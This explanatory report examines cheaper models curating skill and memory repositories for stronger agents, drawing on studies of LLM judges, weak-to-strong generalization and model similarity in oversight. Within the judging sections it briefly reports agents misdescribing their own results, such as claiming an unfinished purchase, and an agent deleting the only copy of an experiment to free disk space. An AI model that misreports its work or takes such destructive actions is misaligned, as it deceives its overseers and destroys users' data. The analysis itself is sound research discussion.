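# Cheaper AI models as curators of the guidance that stronger agents inherit

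## What does it mean for a cheaper model to decide what a stronger agent inherits?

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, carries out a task by taking actions. The model reads the task, issues a command such as a web search, a line of code or a change to a database, reads the result, and repeats this until it finishes or gives up. By default, the agent carries nothing over to the next task, because the model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set by training, and these stay the same whether an attempt succeeds or fails. If an agent spends an hour on Monday working out how to get around a faulty tool, it will have to work that out again on Tuesday.

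Developers increasingly deal with this by keeping written lessons. A model called the curator reads the record of past work, selects what is worth keeping and writes it down. Later agents, called executors, are given that text when they carry out similar tasks. One model can do both jobs, but the operator (the person or company running the agent) can also give the curating to a separate, cheaper model. A strong executor then works from lessons that a less capable model chose and worded.

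*Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the agent-memory company Zep AI, compares written procedures with two other ways to help an agent benefit from experience. One is fine-tuning, which means further training on the agent's successful runs. This changes the model's weights, but the result works only for that model, and people can hardly inspect or undo it. The other is giving the agent its old transcripts, which is easy, but transcripts are long and full of details that mattered only once. A written procedure is short, a person can correct it, and any model can read it, so it can pass from a weak model to a strong one, or from this year's model to next year's.

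### Trajectories, skills and the repository

The raw material for the guidance is the trajectory, a record of what the agent observed, what it did and how things turned out in one attempt at a task. Most of a trajectory is of no further use. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) calls a single stretch of such work a "run", in which the agent receives an event, completes its task and saves information about what happened.

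Take an invented case. An accounts agent has to total a customer's unpaid invoices. The billing tool returns at most 50 invoices per request and gives no sign that more exist. On its first attempt the agent adds up 50 invoices and reports a total that is too low. On a second attempt it finds the round number suspicious, asks for another page and gets the right answer. The lesson in those two trajectories takes a few lines, and a curator might store it as a skill, a short reusable document on how to do one kind of task:

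```
---
name: total-open-invoices
description: Use when a task asks for a sum or count
  over a customer's invoices.
---
# Total a customer's open invoices

1. Request invoices with status "open", starting at page 1.
2. If a page holds exactly 50 invoices, request the next one.
   The billing tool does not warn that more exist.
3. Add the amounts only after a page with fewer than 50.

If a page fails to load twice, stop and ask the user.
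```

The layout follows a format that Anthropic published as an open standard in December 2025, and the coding agents Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, can both load it. A header gives the skill's name and says when to use it, and the instructions follow. Chalef and colleagues explain that an agent first sees only the header and opens the body if the skill seems to apply. The curator's wording of the header therefore matters a good deal, because an executor will never open a sound procedure if its header is misleading. All the stored skills together are called the repository.

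### One turn of the cycle

*SkillOS* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the process in mathematical notation. Tasks arrive one at a time, and the agent must finish task t before it sees the next. S(t) denotes the repository at that moment.

A search function first picks out the few skills in S(t) that look relevant to the task. SkillOS uses BM25, a standard formula from search engines that ranks documents by the words they share with the query. The executor then attempts the task with those skills in view, which produces a trajectory. Something or someone judges whether the attempt succeeded. The curator receives the trajectory, the verdict and the related skills already in store, and returns a list of edits, c(t). Each edit inserts a new skill, updates an existing one or deletes one. Ordinary software carries out the edits:

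S(t+1) = Apply(S(t), c(t))

The next repository is the current one with the curator's edits applied. In the invoice case, c(2) would insert the file above. Some weeks later, an attempt might fail because a customer has invoices in two currencies, and the curator would update the skill with a step about currencies. If the billing company then changes its tool to return everything at once, the right edit is to change or delete the step about pages. An executor that searches the repository afterward gets the current wording and cannot see earlier versions.

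The trajectory does not appear in the equation, so it can influence S(t+1) only through c(t). If the curator returns an empty list, the repository is the same as if the agent had never attempted the task. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) observes that an agent has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next, and the same is true of the curator. Evidence on whether an edit was good arrives only when a later executor meets a related task, and by then other edits have changed the repository too. Ouyang and colleagues built their training method around this delay. They group related tasks, let the curator edit the repository after each one, and reward the curator according to how often the executor succeeds on the remaining tasks in the group.

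### Four jobs that experiments often merge

"Guidance from a weaker model" can describe different arrangements, because producing a repository of guidance involves four jobs. An agent attempts tasks, a judge decides which attempts succeeded, a writer turns the attempts into lessons, and a maintainer merges, corrects and removes existing lessons. One model may do all four jobs, or a different party may do each.

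The experience that guidance is drawn from limits how much it can help, however well it is written. Chalef and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5, a strong model, attempt 97 customer-service tasks for a simulated bank four times each. They compiled skills, or written procedures, from its successes and gave them to three cheaper models facing the same tasks. The skills raised the cheaper models' success rate by 17.0 percentage points on tasks that Opus had passed all four times. On tasks that Opus had never passed, the gain was 0.6 points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The comparison is exploratory, and the cheaper models were repeating the tasks the skills came from, but the pattern is what one would expect when procedures are written only from successes.

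If the model that writes the guidance relies on a wrong verdict about whether an attempt succeeded, it will accurately record a bad method. The curator in SkillOS works from a self-judged verdict, with no outside check. Zep's service stores the agent's own report of success separately from any independent confirmation, and only attempts confirmed by a tool, an authorised person or an external system can support a new skill. Operators can also buy judging as a separate feature, such as "outcomes", which Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes as scoring an agent's work against a rubric. The writing tool Spiral uses it to hold back drafts that fall short. Spiral draws its rubric from stored memory, so its judge also depends on curated text.

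Writing and maintaining guidance are easy to confuse because one model often does both. Chalef and colleagues separate them because checking claims is a narrower task than writing procedures. Their Reflector model proposes skills and changes. Their Curator model, a narrower use of the term than the one here, checks each claim against the evidence and decides what enters the collection. Maintenance has its own failures. In one of their test scenarios, two versions of a task needed opposite rules, one for songs a user had "liked and downloaded" and the other for songs "liked or downloaded". The compiler kept a single rule, and two of the executor set-ups did worse with the skills than without them.

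| | Experience | Judge | Writer | Maintainer | Executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | the executor's own attempts | self-judged | a trained model with 8 billion parameters | the same model | from Qwen3-8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Chalef and colleagues, business tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 | the benchmark's checker | Reflector, model not named | Curator, model not named | GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |

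Only SkillOS, when it pairs its small curator with Gemini 2.5 Pro, has a less capable model turn a strong agent's experience into guidance for that same agent. The Zep experiment passes guidance from a strong model's experience to weaker executors. It cannot show how capable the writer has to be, because Chalef and colleagues do not name the models that wrote and checked the guidance.

### Two ways for a curator to be weaker

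A curator is weak if it is less capable than its executor at the tasks themselves, but it may still be good at curating. Ouyang and colleagues report that their 8-billion-parameter curator, once trained for the job, curated better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far more capable model in general.

Some curators are weaker than their executors from the start, because the operator pairs a small curator with a large executor. The executor's trajectories may contain moves worth keeping that the curator does not recognise. This case is easier to investigate, because the operator can run a stronger curator over the same trajectories and compare the two repositories.

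A curator can also become weaker than the executor when the executor is upgraded. Suppose an operator uses the best available model for both roles, then replaces the executor with a newer, stronger model after a thousand tasks. The new executor inherits a repository, S(1001), built from a thousand sets of edits by the weaker model. The old trajectories also came from that weaker model. They may be full of workarounds for difficulties the new model does not have, and they cannot contain methods that only the new model would have found. Running a better curator over the old records helps somewhat, if they are still available. Zep's service, for example, lets later rounds of compilation use a successful record that no skill cites, but stops offering the record if it stays unused.

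The second situation is likely to be the more common, since it arises in any repository that an operator keeps through a model upgrade, including those of operators who never economised on the curator. (Guidance also goes out of date as tools and tasks change, whoever wrote it.)

### Why operators use cheaper curators

The obvious reason to have a cheaper model decide what a stronger agent inherits is price. AI companies charge by the token, a word or a fragment of one, and prices differ widely within a single family of models. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* puts the price of Luna, the cheapest of three models, 80% below that of the flagship, Sol. OpenAI's developer guide recommends Luna for "efficient, high-volume workloads".

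Curating fits that description well. In the banking tests of Chalef and colleagues, a successful attempt used between 0.2 and 2.3 million tokens, counting everything the model processed. The finished record is shorter, but an agent that performs 1,000 tasks a day and leaves a 50,000-token record of each gives its curator 50 million tokens to read daily. Reading them with Luna costs a fifth as much as with Sol, and the operator pays whether or not the day's work contained anything new.

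Curators also tend to run in the background, when the agent is idle. Budget is then a better reason than speed to use a small model, because nobody waits for the result, but the work draws on the same budget as the work users asked for. OpenAI's Codex can skip a round of memory generation when the user's remaining allowance falls below a set threshold, according to OpenAI's *Memories*.

### What deployed systems do

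Companies already sell or distribute curators of this kind. Their documentation shows that a weak curator is usually an option the operator can choose, and less often the default.

Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, writes skills in one process and maintains them in another. A background review creates new skills about every ten turns. Nous Research's *Curator* describes the maintenance process, which starts when at least seven days have passed since its last run and the agent has been idle for two hours. The first phase uses no language model. It marks skills as stale after a period without use and later archives them, though the user can restore them. The default periods are 14 and 30 days, but another passage of the same document gives 30 and 90. Disuse is weak evidence that a skill is worthless, and Nous Research gives never-used skills a grace period because "zero uses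 is absence of evidence, not proof the skill is disposable".

In a second phase, a model reviews the skills and decides whether to keep, correct, merge or archive each one. Nous Research leaves this phase off by default because it uses tokens on every run and makes broad changes to the collection. A full sweep typically takes 50 to 100 model calls. The reviewer is the user's main chat model unless the user assigns another, and the documentation explains how to choose a cheaper one, using Google's Gemini 3 Flash as an example. A Hermes user therefore gets a weak reviewer only by turning this phase on and choosing a cheaper model for it.

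Anthropic's version is called "dreaming" and is still a research preview. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, a dream takes an existing memory store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions, and produces a new store with duplicates merged, outdated entries replaced and new insights added. It leaves the original untouched, so the operator can compare the two and discard the result. The operator picks the model from a list that covers the Fable, Opus and Sonnet lines but not Haiku, Anthropic's small model, so the cheapest curators are unavailable. The gap between curator and executor can still be wide. An operator could, for example, dream with Sonnet 4.6 for an agent that runs on Fable 5.2. Cost grows roughly in proportion to the number and length of the sessions, which gives operators a reason to choose a cheaper curator.

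Operators can also steer a dream with written instructions. Anthropic's sample instruction is to focus on coding style and "ignore one-off debugging notes". That may be sensible, but a note about a one-time fault is sometimes the only record of how to fix it. An instruction like this excludes a whole class of experience, however capable the curator is.

In Codex, one model extracts memories from each conversation separately, and another consolidates them into a common set of files. OpenAI provides a setting for each model. *Codex Built-In Memory Deep Dive* (Vaughan, 2026), an independent guide, shows a configuration with a cheaper model for extraction and a more capable one for consolidation, because extraction runs once per session and can mean many calls. This saves money, but it means the cheaper model discards most of the record before the stronger one sees it. The consolidating model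 can reword and reorder what it receives, but has little chance of restoring a lesson that the extracting model passed over. OpenAI advises users to keep rules that must always apply in an instruction file or in documentation stored with the project's code, and to treat memories as an aid to recall.

It is less clear which models Codex uses when the user leaves both settings blank. OpenAI's *Chronicle*, the documentation for a feature that builds memories from the user's screen, says Codex uses the user's default Codex model. Aident AI's *Codex Memory Uses Models You Did Not Choose* relays an August 2026 bug report from a user who traced the program's code and found that it defaults to Luna for extraction and Terra, the mid-priced model, for consolidation. OpenAI's documentation does not confirm those defaults. If the bug report is right, someone who runs Codex on Sol and never opens the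 memory settings has two weaker models curating the agent's memories without having chosen either.

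## Where can a weak curator go wrong, and what does each mistake cost?

A weak curator can keep a useless or harmful lesson (a false admission), or discard or overlook a valuable one (a false rejection). Both mistakes do damage, but only a false admission leaves something in the repository for people to find.

Suppose two requests to the billing tool happen to fail on a Monday, and the accounts agent's curator saves a file with the rule "do not run billing jobs on Mondays". Each time an executor retrieves the rule, it puts off a job for no reason. The harm continues until someone deletes the rule. An operator can trace the delay to the rule because the trajectory records which file the executor opened.

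A weak curator might instead discard the trajectory in which the agent found a round number suspicious and asked for a second page of invoices. The next executor then adds up 50 invoices and reports a total that is too low. This looks like an ordinary mistake on a tricky task, and the executor would have made the same one with no repository. No file links the failure to the curator's decision weeks earlier. The only evidence is the old trajectory, if the operator kept it, and someone would have to reread discarded trajectories to find it.

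*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes an audit of this sort. The researchers had two models reread in full 150 trajectories that five benchmarks had scored as failures, to separate real failures from evaluator mistakes and broken tasks. Because the sample included only trajectories scored as failures, the audit can estimate how often benchmarks fail good work, but not how often they pass bad work. Inspecting a repository has the reverse limitation, because it covers only what the curator accepted and so can reveal false admissions but not good guidance that the curator rejected.

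The harm from a false rejection depends on how reliably the executor can rediscover the missing method. If it can do so whenever it needs the method, the operator loses some time and tokens, but if it found the method only once in twenty attempts, the operator loses most of the successes that a written note would have produced.

### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, an agent produces 1,000 trajectories. Of these, 160 contain an ordinary lesson, 40 contain an advanced lesson that only a stronger model would recognise, and 800 contain no lesson. A weak curator and a strong one each review all of them.

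| | Trajectories | Weak curator keeps | Strong curator keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lesson | 160 | 144 (90%) | 144 (90%) |
| Advanced lesson | 40 | 4 (10%) | 36 (90%) |
| No lesson | 800 | 40 (5%) | 40 (5%) |
| Entries in the repository | | 188 | 220 |
| Useful entries | | 148 (79%) | 180 (82%) |

The strong curator kept 36 advanced lessons and the weak one kept 4, but counting the useless entries in a small sample would not reliably distinguish their repositories. On average, 50 random entries would include about 11 useless ones from the weak curator's repository and 9 from the strong curator's, and chance could easily produce or reverse a difference that small.

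Precision, the share of accepted items that deserved acceptance, is 79% for the weak curator and 82% for the strong one. Recall is the share of deserving items that the curator accepted. There were 200 lessons to find, and recall is 74% for the weak curator and 90% for the strong one. An operator can estimate precision by reading the repository, but calculating recall requires knowing how many lessons the trajectories contained, and that number isn't readily available outside an invented example.

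Precision is also much more sensitive to keeping empty trajectories than to missing advanced lessons. If the weak curator had missed all 40 advanced lessons, 78% of its entries would still be useful. If it had kept 10% of the empty trajectories instead of 5%, the figure would have dropped to 65%. An operator who monitors the repository's quality will therefore notice if the curator starts letting in more useless material, but probably won't notice if it misses the best material.

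The discards are more revealing. The weak curator threw away 812 trajectories, of which 52 held a lesson, so a reader who checked 100 discards would expect to find about six lessons. But that reader has to be able to recognise an advanced lesson, because a weak curator rereading its own discards may well miss the same 36 advanced lessons again.

Both curators admitted 40 useless entries, so the weak curator's extra losses come entirely from missing the 32 advanced lessons that only the strong one kept. If each lesson would have applied to five later tasks and raised the executor's chance of success by 20 percentage points, the operator loses 32 × 5 × 0.2 = 32 successful tasks. The loss could be far smaller if a strong executor easily rediscovers such methods, or larger if advanced lessons apply to the tasks that matter most.

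All of this assumes that a weak curator recognises 10% of the advanced lessons and a strong one recognises 90%. Whether real models differ that much depends on how well a weaker model can judge a stronger model's work.

### Is checking easier than doing?

The assumption may be too pessimistic, because an answer can be easier to check than to find. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 takes some effort, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 gives the right product. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Variation in Verification* that this gap appears in several fields. If it holds for agents' work, a curator can recognise a good method that it would never have found.

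The argument is strongest when the result doesn't depend on the curator's own judgment, as when a program either passes or fails its tests. *OpenComputer* (2026) reports a comparison of coded checks and a language model on 120 computer tasks that human annotators had also graded. The coded checks, which inspected the state of the application after the agent finished, matched the human grades on 113 tasks. The language model, working from the same checklist, matched them on 95. The gap was larger for terminal work and similar tasks, where the evidence may be in logs that are no longer on the screen.

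Without such a check, the model has to rely on its own understanding of the task. Zhou and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o and 14 open models of between 2 billion and 72 billion parameters. Each model solved problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judged the others' solutions without seeing the right answers. The judges rejected correct solutions more often on harder problems. Their written reasoning suggests this happens because a judge tends to work out its own answer and compare. When its own answer is wrong, a correct solution looks wrong to it. On hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained an error of this kind.

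The worked example depends on a similar mechanism. An advanced lesson comes from a task the curator would have got wrong, so comparing the executor's method with the curator's own is the wrong way to judge the lesson.

Stronger models' mistakes were also harder to catch. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues found that weak models contradict themselves or make visible slips, whereas a strong model may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently to a wrong conclusion. A weak curator reading a strong executor's trajectories would therefore also be prone to false admissions.

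In the same experiment, most judges accepted the large majority of correct solutions, and accepted slightly more of them when the solver was strong. This seems to favour weak curators, but for this comparison the researchers used only problems that every model, including the weakest, had solved at least once in 64 attempts. That made the comparison between solvers fair, and it excluded the problems that only a strong model could solve.

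Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, went to the difficult end. They collected 200 proofs that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had written for recent olympiad problems, and mathematicians graded all 1,860 steps. Of the 29 models they then tested as checkers, the weaker ones marked nearly every step correct. The scores for Llama 3.3 70B imply that it accepted about 98% of the sound steps and caught only about 10% of the faulty ones. GPT-5 did far better, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good items accepted and the share of bad items rejected, so a judge that always gives the same answer scores 50%.)

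Even on this test, model size predicted performance imperfectly. The 20-billion-parameter open model gpt-oss-20B reached 75.2%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 at 70.6%. Paying for a stronger judge does not always help either. When Zhou and colleagues used judges to filter solutions, GPT-4o had little advantage over the small Qwen2.5-7B on the very easiest and very hardest problems, or on the output of strong models, and both judges were of little use in those cases.

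### How well do models judge agents' trajectories?

A mathematical solution is all on the page, but a trajectory may run to hundreds of steps. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out that a failure may show only briefly, in one screenshot among many, and that a success may come by a route nobody expected. Advanced lessons can also fairly be described as unexpected routes that work.

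Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 trajectories from web agents for *AgentRewardBench*. Six experts decided which attempts had succeeded, and the researchers compared those decisions with the verdicts of 12 language-model judges. No judge had a precision above 70%. Even the best judge passed failures as successes, and they made up about three in ten of the trajectories it passed. A curator that relied on it would have written up those failures as sound procedures.

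The judges often accepted the agent's account of what had happened. In one case, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened a product from the first row and wrote that it was the right one, and the judge agreed. In another, a user asked the agent to buy cereal. The agent only added it to the shopping basket, but the judge described a completed purchase. A stronger executor could make this problem worse if it writes more convincing accounts of its work.

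The cheaper judge in this test accepted more failures than the stronger one but rejected less good work. With a text description of the final page as evidence, GPT-4o had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%, while the smaller GPT-4o mini had a precision of 61.5% and a recall of 86.1%. The benchmarks' own rules had higher precision than any of the language models, at 83.8%, but also the lowest recall, at 55.9%. One rule rejected an agent's answer because it was a full sentence naming Acadia National Park instead of the park's name alone. Coded checks did much better in *OpenComputer*, where they examined the application's state. This contrast suggests that replacing a weak curator with a rigid rule can exchange one cause of false rejections for another.

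The models in that test are now old. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on longer work. It used 1,373 pairs of an instruction and a recording of someone carrying out a computer task, with a median of 121 steps. People, not agents, made the recordings. To produce convincing failures, the researchers had annotators carry out two very similar instructions and then swapped the recordings, so each swapped recording shows competent, complete work that does not quite match its new instruction.

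The researchers divided the evaluation items into a hard set and a simple set. Some judges could search the recording with tools, and others received it all at once. The table gives selected results, in percent.

| Judge | How it read the recording | Valid work accepted, hard set | Invalid work rejected, hard set | Balanced accuracy, hard set | Balanced accuracy, simple set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
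| GPT-5.5 | with tools | 71.8 | 90.0 | 80.9 | 92.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | all at once | 56.4 | 80.7 | 68.6 | 84.4 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | all at once | 93.8 | 61.5 | 77.6 | 96.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | all at once | 91.2 | 49.5 | 70.3 | 91.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | with tools | 43.2 | 61.1 | 52.2 | 87.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | with tools | 58.6 | 45.5 | 52.1 | 75.2 |

Claude Haiku 4.5, a judge an operator might pick to save money, performed well on the simple set but barely better than chance on the hard set, where it rejected more than half of the valid work. An operator who had tested it only on routine tasks would not have seen this problem.

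The small Qwen models accepted over 90% of the valid work in the hard set, far more than GPT-5.5 did under either arrangement. Their weakness was accepting failed work. The direction of the error varies from model to model, so it is too simple to say that weak curators reject good work. GPT-5.5's results also changed by 12 points with the way it read the recording. Two features of the test limit what it can show about curators. The researchers chose the hard items partly by the mistakes of three open-weight models, so the set is bound to be hard for similar models. And the failures are all near misses, with none of the crashes and endless loops that agents also produce. False rejections are the neglected error, but Lù and colleagues point out that they remove useful examples from whatever a later model learns from.

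After judging whether a run succeeded, a curator also has to find the step that made the difference, and even strong models do this badly. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked six leading models to find the first mistake in agent trajectories that human annotators had already labeled. The best results were 26.8% on software engineering and 32.3% on computer use. Every model also tended either to flag sound work or to miss real failures. Finding a mistake differs from finding a clever move, but both require seeing which of many steps mattered. If these results carry over, the 90% assumed for the strong curator in the worked example is too high.

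A curator can draw harmful guidance from a successful run. One agent in the collection ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark scored the run as solved. A curator that trusted the score might have stored the deletion as a useful technique for full disks, and knowing exactly which tasks succeeded would not have prevented this.

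Rahman and colleagues also have the best evidence in favour of small curators. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Scout, on trajectories with human labels, and it located first mistakes better than much larger models did, even in a scientific field that its training had not covered. When Scout chose among several attempts by an agent at terminal tasks, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. During training, the researchers scored Scout by multiplying the share of sound steps it left alone by the share of faulty steps it caught. A model that approves everything scores 1 × 0 = 0 under this rule, but would score 0.5 under a simple average. With good labels and a training method that penalises a bias towards approving or rejecting steps, a small model can therefore learn to judge work that it could not have done itself, but a cheap off-the-shelf general-purpose model has had neither.

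### Random mistakes and systematic ones

The judge's accuracy may not matter much. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory system that predates SkillOS and tests this on online shopping tasks. The agent writes lessons from both successes and failures, and a language model judges which is which. That judge was right 72.7% of the time. The paper also simulates better and worse judges by randomly flipping a fixed share of the true verdicts. The agent's success rate was similar whether the judge was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and highest when it was always right.

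This result is reassuring about random errors, but a weak curator's mistakes are unlikely to be random. Random flips fall on easy and hard trajectories alike. In the worked example, a judge that wrongly discarded a random 10% of all trajectories would lose about 4 of the 40 advanced lessons. A judge that was wrong only about those 40 trajectories, out of 1,000, would lose all 40 lessons while being 96% accurate, which is better than any of the imperfect judges in the simulation. The experiment also cannot measure what is lost when a curator rejects a trajectory, because ReasoningBank adds all its new lessons to the store. A false verdict there makes the agent write the wrong kind of lesson from a trajectory, but the trajectory is not discarded.

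Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, give a reason to expect mistakes with a pattern. They measured how similar two models are by how far their answers agree beyond what their accuracy would produce anyway. In the simplest form of the measure:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right on 81% of questions and both be wrong on 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. If they are actually both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The researchers' full version also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

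They then had nine models judge the free-text answers of others, with no answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers by Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the test, which had an answer key, Llama scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. After the researchers allowed for each model's real accuracy, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the marks it received was still between 0.60 and 0.65 for the five judges with fewer than 32 billion parameters, and between 0.35 and 0.45 for the four larger ones.

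A small curator with this bias would tend to approve what it would have done itself. A much stronger executor's work differs most from that where it draws on knowledge the curator lacks. Goel and colleagues studied answers to exam questions, not agents' trajectories, and found a correlation without showing its cause, so applying their findings about judges to curators is an inference. They also found, across 130 models, that more capable models make more similar mistakes, which makes a second model a less independent check on the first than an operator might hope.

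### Can a strong learner make up for a weak teacher?

Research on weak-to-strong generalization offers some hope. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied how a strong model learns from a weaker one's answers, as a stand-in for people who will one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) summarises their finding that a GPT-4-level model trained only on a GPT-2-level model's labels recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between them, rather than simply copying the weaker model's mistakes.

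Goel and colleagues repeated the experiment with small open models, using 12 teacher–student pairs and 15 language tasks. The students started with an average accuracy of 75.1%, and their teachers, which had been trained for the tasks, scored 79.2%. Students reached 82.5% after learning from the teachers' labels and 86.3% after learning from the true answers. The teachers' labels therefore closed a little under half of the gap between the teachers' accuracy and the accuracy that students reached with the true answers.

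The usual explanation is that the strong model already has most of the relevant knowledge and the weak labels draw it out. Goel and colleagues checked this using test questions that the weak teacher got wrong but a strong student trained on true answers got right. Students trained on the weak labels answered 71.9% of these correctly. They also answered correctly 42.2% of the questions that the teacher got right but the student trained on true answers got wrong, so they had learned some things that only the teacher knew. Students gained more from teachers whose mistakes were unlike their own, so the dissimilarity that makes a model a harsher judge of another's work also seems to make it a more useful teacher.

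Later theory explains when a student will outperform its teacher. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analysed a simplified image-recognition network and showed that, with plenty of data, the student corrects the teacher's wrong labels early in training. Further training can undo part of this benefit. Other explanations attribute the student's advantage to its greater capacity or to limits on how closely it can fit the teacher's labels.

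The improvement is also limited in practice. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students with weak teachers still lag behind students with true labels, and that confident but wrong labels do the most harm when the new data differ from what the teacher knew. Much recent work therefore lets the strong model help determine which labels to trust. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the strong model decides whether it needs the weak label at all. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), it learns from several weak teachers at once and usually ends up giving the most weight to the best one, without being told which that is. *Weak-Driven Learning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an earlier, weaker version of a model to show the current one plausible wrong answers, while still training it toward the true answer. This raised average mathematics scores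 by up to 5.9 points over ordinary training.

A strong executor might likewise recognize a false admission, such as the rule about Mondays, and ignore it. This is less certain than in training, where a student learns from thousands of labels and the good ones can outweigh the bad. An executor gets a handful of skills, presented as instructions, and may have no information that contradicts a wrong one.

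A stronger model can't correct false rejections if it sees only what the curator kept. In the weak-to-strong experiments, the student sees the question and gets only the label from the teacher, so it can conclude that the label is wrong. A curator that discards a trajectory removes the question too. In the worked example, a strong model given all 1,000 trajectories and the weak curator's verdicts could still notice the 36 advanced lessons that the curator had marked as worthless. If it had only the 188 entries in the repository, it would have no record of those lessons to learn from.

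## Can guidance written by a weaker model help a stronger agent?

A strong executor can gain from the lessons a weak curator kept, but not from those it discarded. In most of the experiments below it did gain, though often by less than it would have with a stronger curator. In some experiments the weak model wrote and maintained the guidance, while in others it only made the mistakes that the guidance corrects.

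### Seven curators for the same executors

*Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison. It tested seven models as curators for each of three fixed executors: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B. The smallest curator, Qwen3.5-9B, has 9 billion parameters. The executor worked through a set of tasks in batches, and after each batch the curator read the new trajectories and revised the guidance. All seven curators had the same instructions and edit budget. The executor supplied the experience, so the weak model only had to write and maintain the guidance.

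The tasks came from three benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problem reports from software projects, MCP-Atlas has 500 requests that each need three to six calls to outside tools, and SkillsBench has 86 tasks from 11 fields, including data analysis and document processing. On MCP-Atlas the curators could edit prompts and memory notes as well as skills.

For an executor f and a curator e, the gain is the difference between two success rates:

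gain(f, e) = success rate of f with e's guidance − success rate of f without it

A curator's score is its average gain over the three executors:

score(e) = [gain(Opus, e) + gain(Sonnet, e) + gain(Qwen, e)] / 3

When Opus 4.6 curated on SWE-bench Verified, for example, the three executors gained 2.2, 2.8 and 17.3 percentage points, which gives a score of 7.4. When Qwen3.5-9B curated, they gained 2.2, 0.0 and 18.1 points, for a score of 6.8. These are all the scores, in percentage points:

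| Curator | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.4 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.0 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.8 | 1.0 | 3.8 |

The best and worst curators were never more than 3.1 points apart, and a different model came first on each benchmark. The models differ far more in how well they do the tasks themselves. Working alone, Opus 4.6 solved 74.2% of the SWE-bench tasks and Qwen3-32B solved 3.6%, yet Qwen3-32B's guidance led to slightly higher scores there than Opus's. Lin and colleagues conclude that operators should spend on the executor. As an executor, Qwen3-235B with its best curator trailed Opus with its worst by 18.6 to 35.2 points, depending on the benchmark.

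The SkillsBench task flink-query, which involves processing a log of computing jobs, illustrates how a small model can write a skill as useful as a stronger model's. Without a skill, Opus 4.6 did not filter for the records that mark a job as finished, and scored 0.67 out of 1. With a skill from either Qwen3.5-9B or Opus 4.6, it scored 1.0. The two skills list the same five steps: select the submission records, select the finish records, count each submission separately, output each job's number with its count, and end a session after a ten-minute gap. They differ only in their instructions for coding the sessions.

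The curator in this case started from a nearly correct program that lacked one filter. Noticing the missing filter is much easier than writing the whole program, which may be why the 9-billion-parameter model managed it. Both skills are also close to a recipe for this one task, so the case is weak evidence about how well a small model words a lesson for tasks it has not seen.

### What the average gains can hide

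On SWE-bench Verified, most of the benefit went to the weakest executor, Qwen3-235B. It gained 14.3 to 19.3 points, whichever model curated the guidance, while Opus gained 1.0 to 3.6 and Sonnet 0.0 to 2.8. Opus and Sonnet had so little to gain that the choice of curator could hardly make much difference to their scores.

On MCP-Atlas, Opus benefited more from the stronger curators. Guidance from any of the three Claude models raised its success rate by 3.4 to 3.6 points (17 or 18 more tasks out of 500), while guidance from Qwen3.5-9B raised it by 1.6 points (8 more tasks). The difference could be chance, but it suggests that more capable curators write more useful guidance for Opus. Averaging over the three executors makes this difference harder to see.

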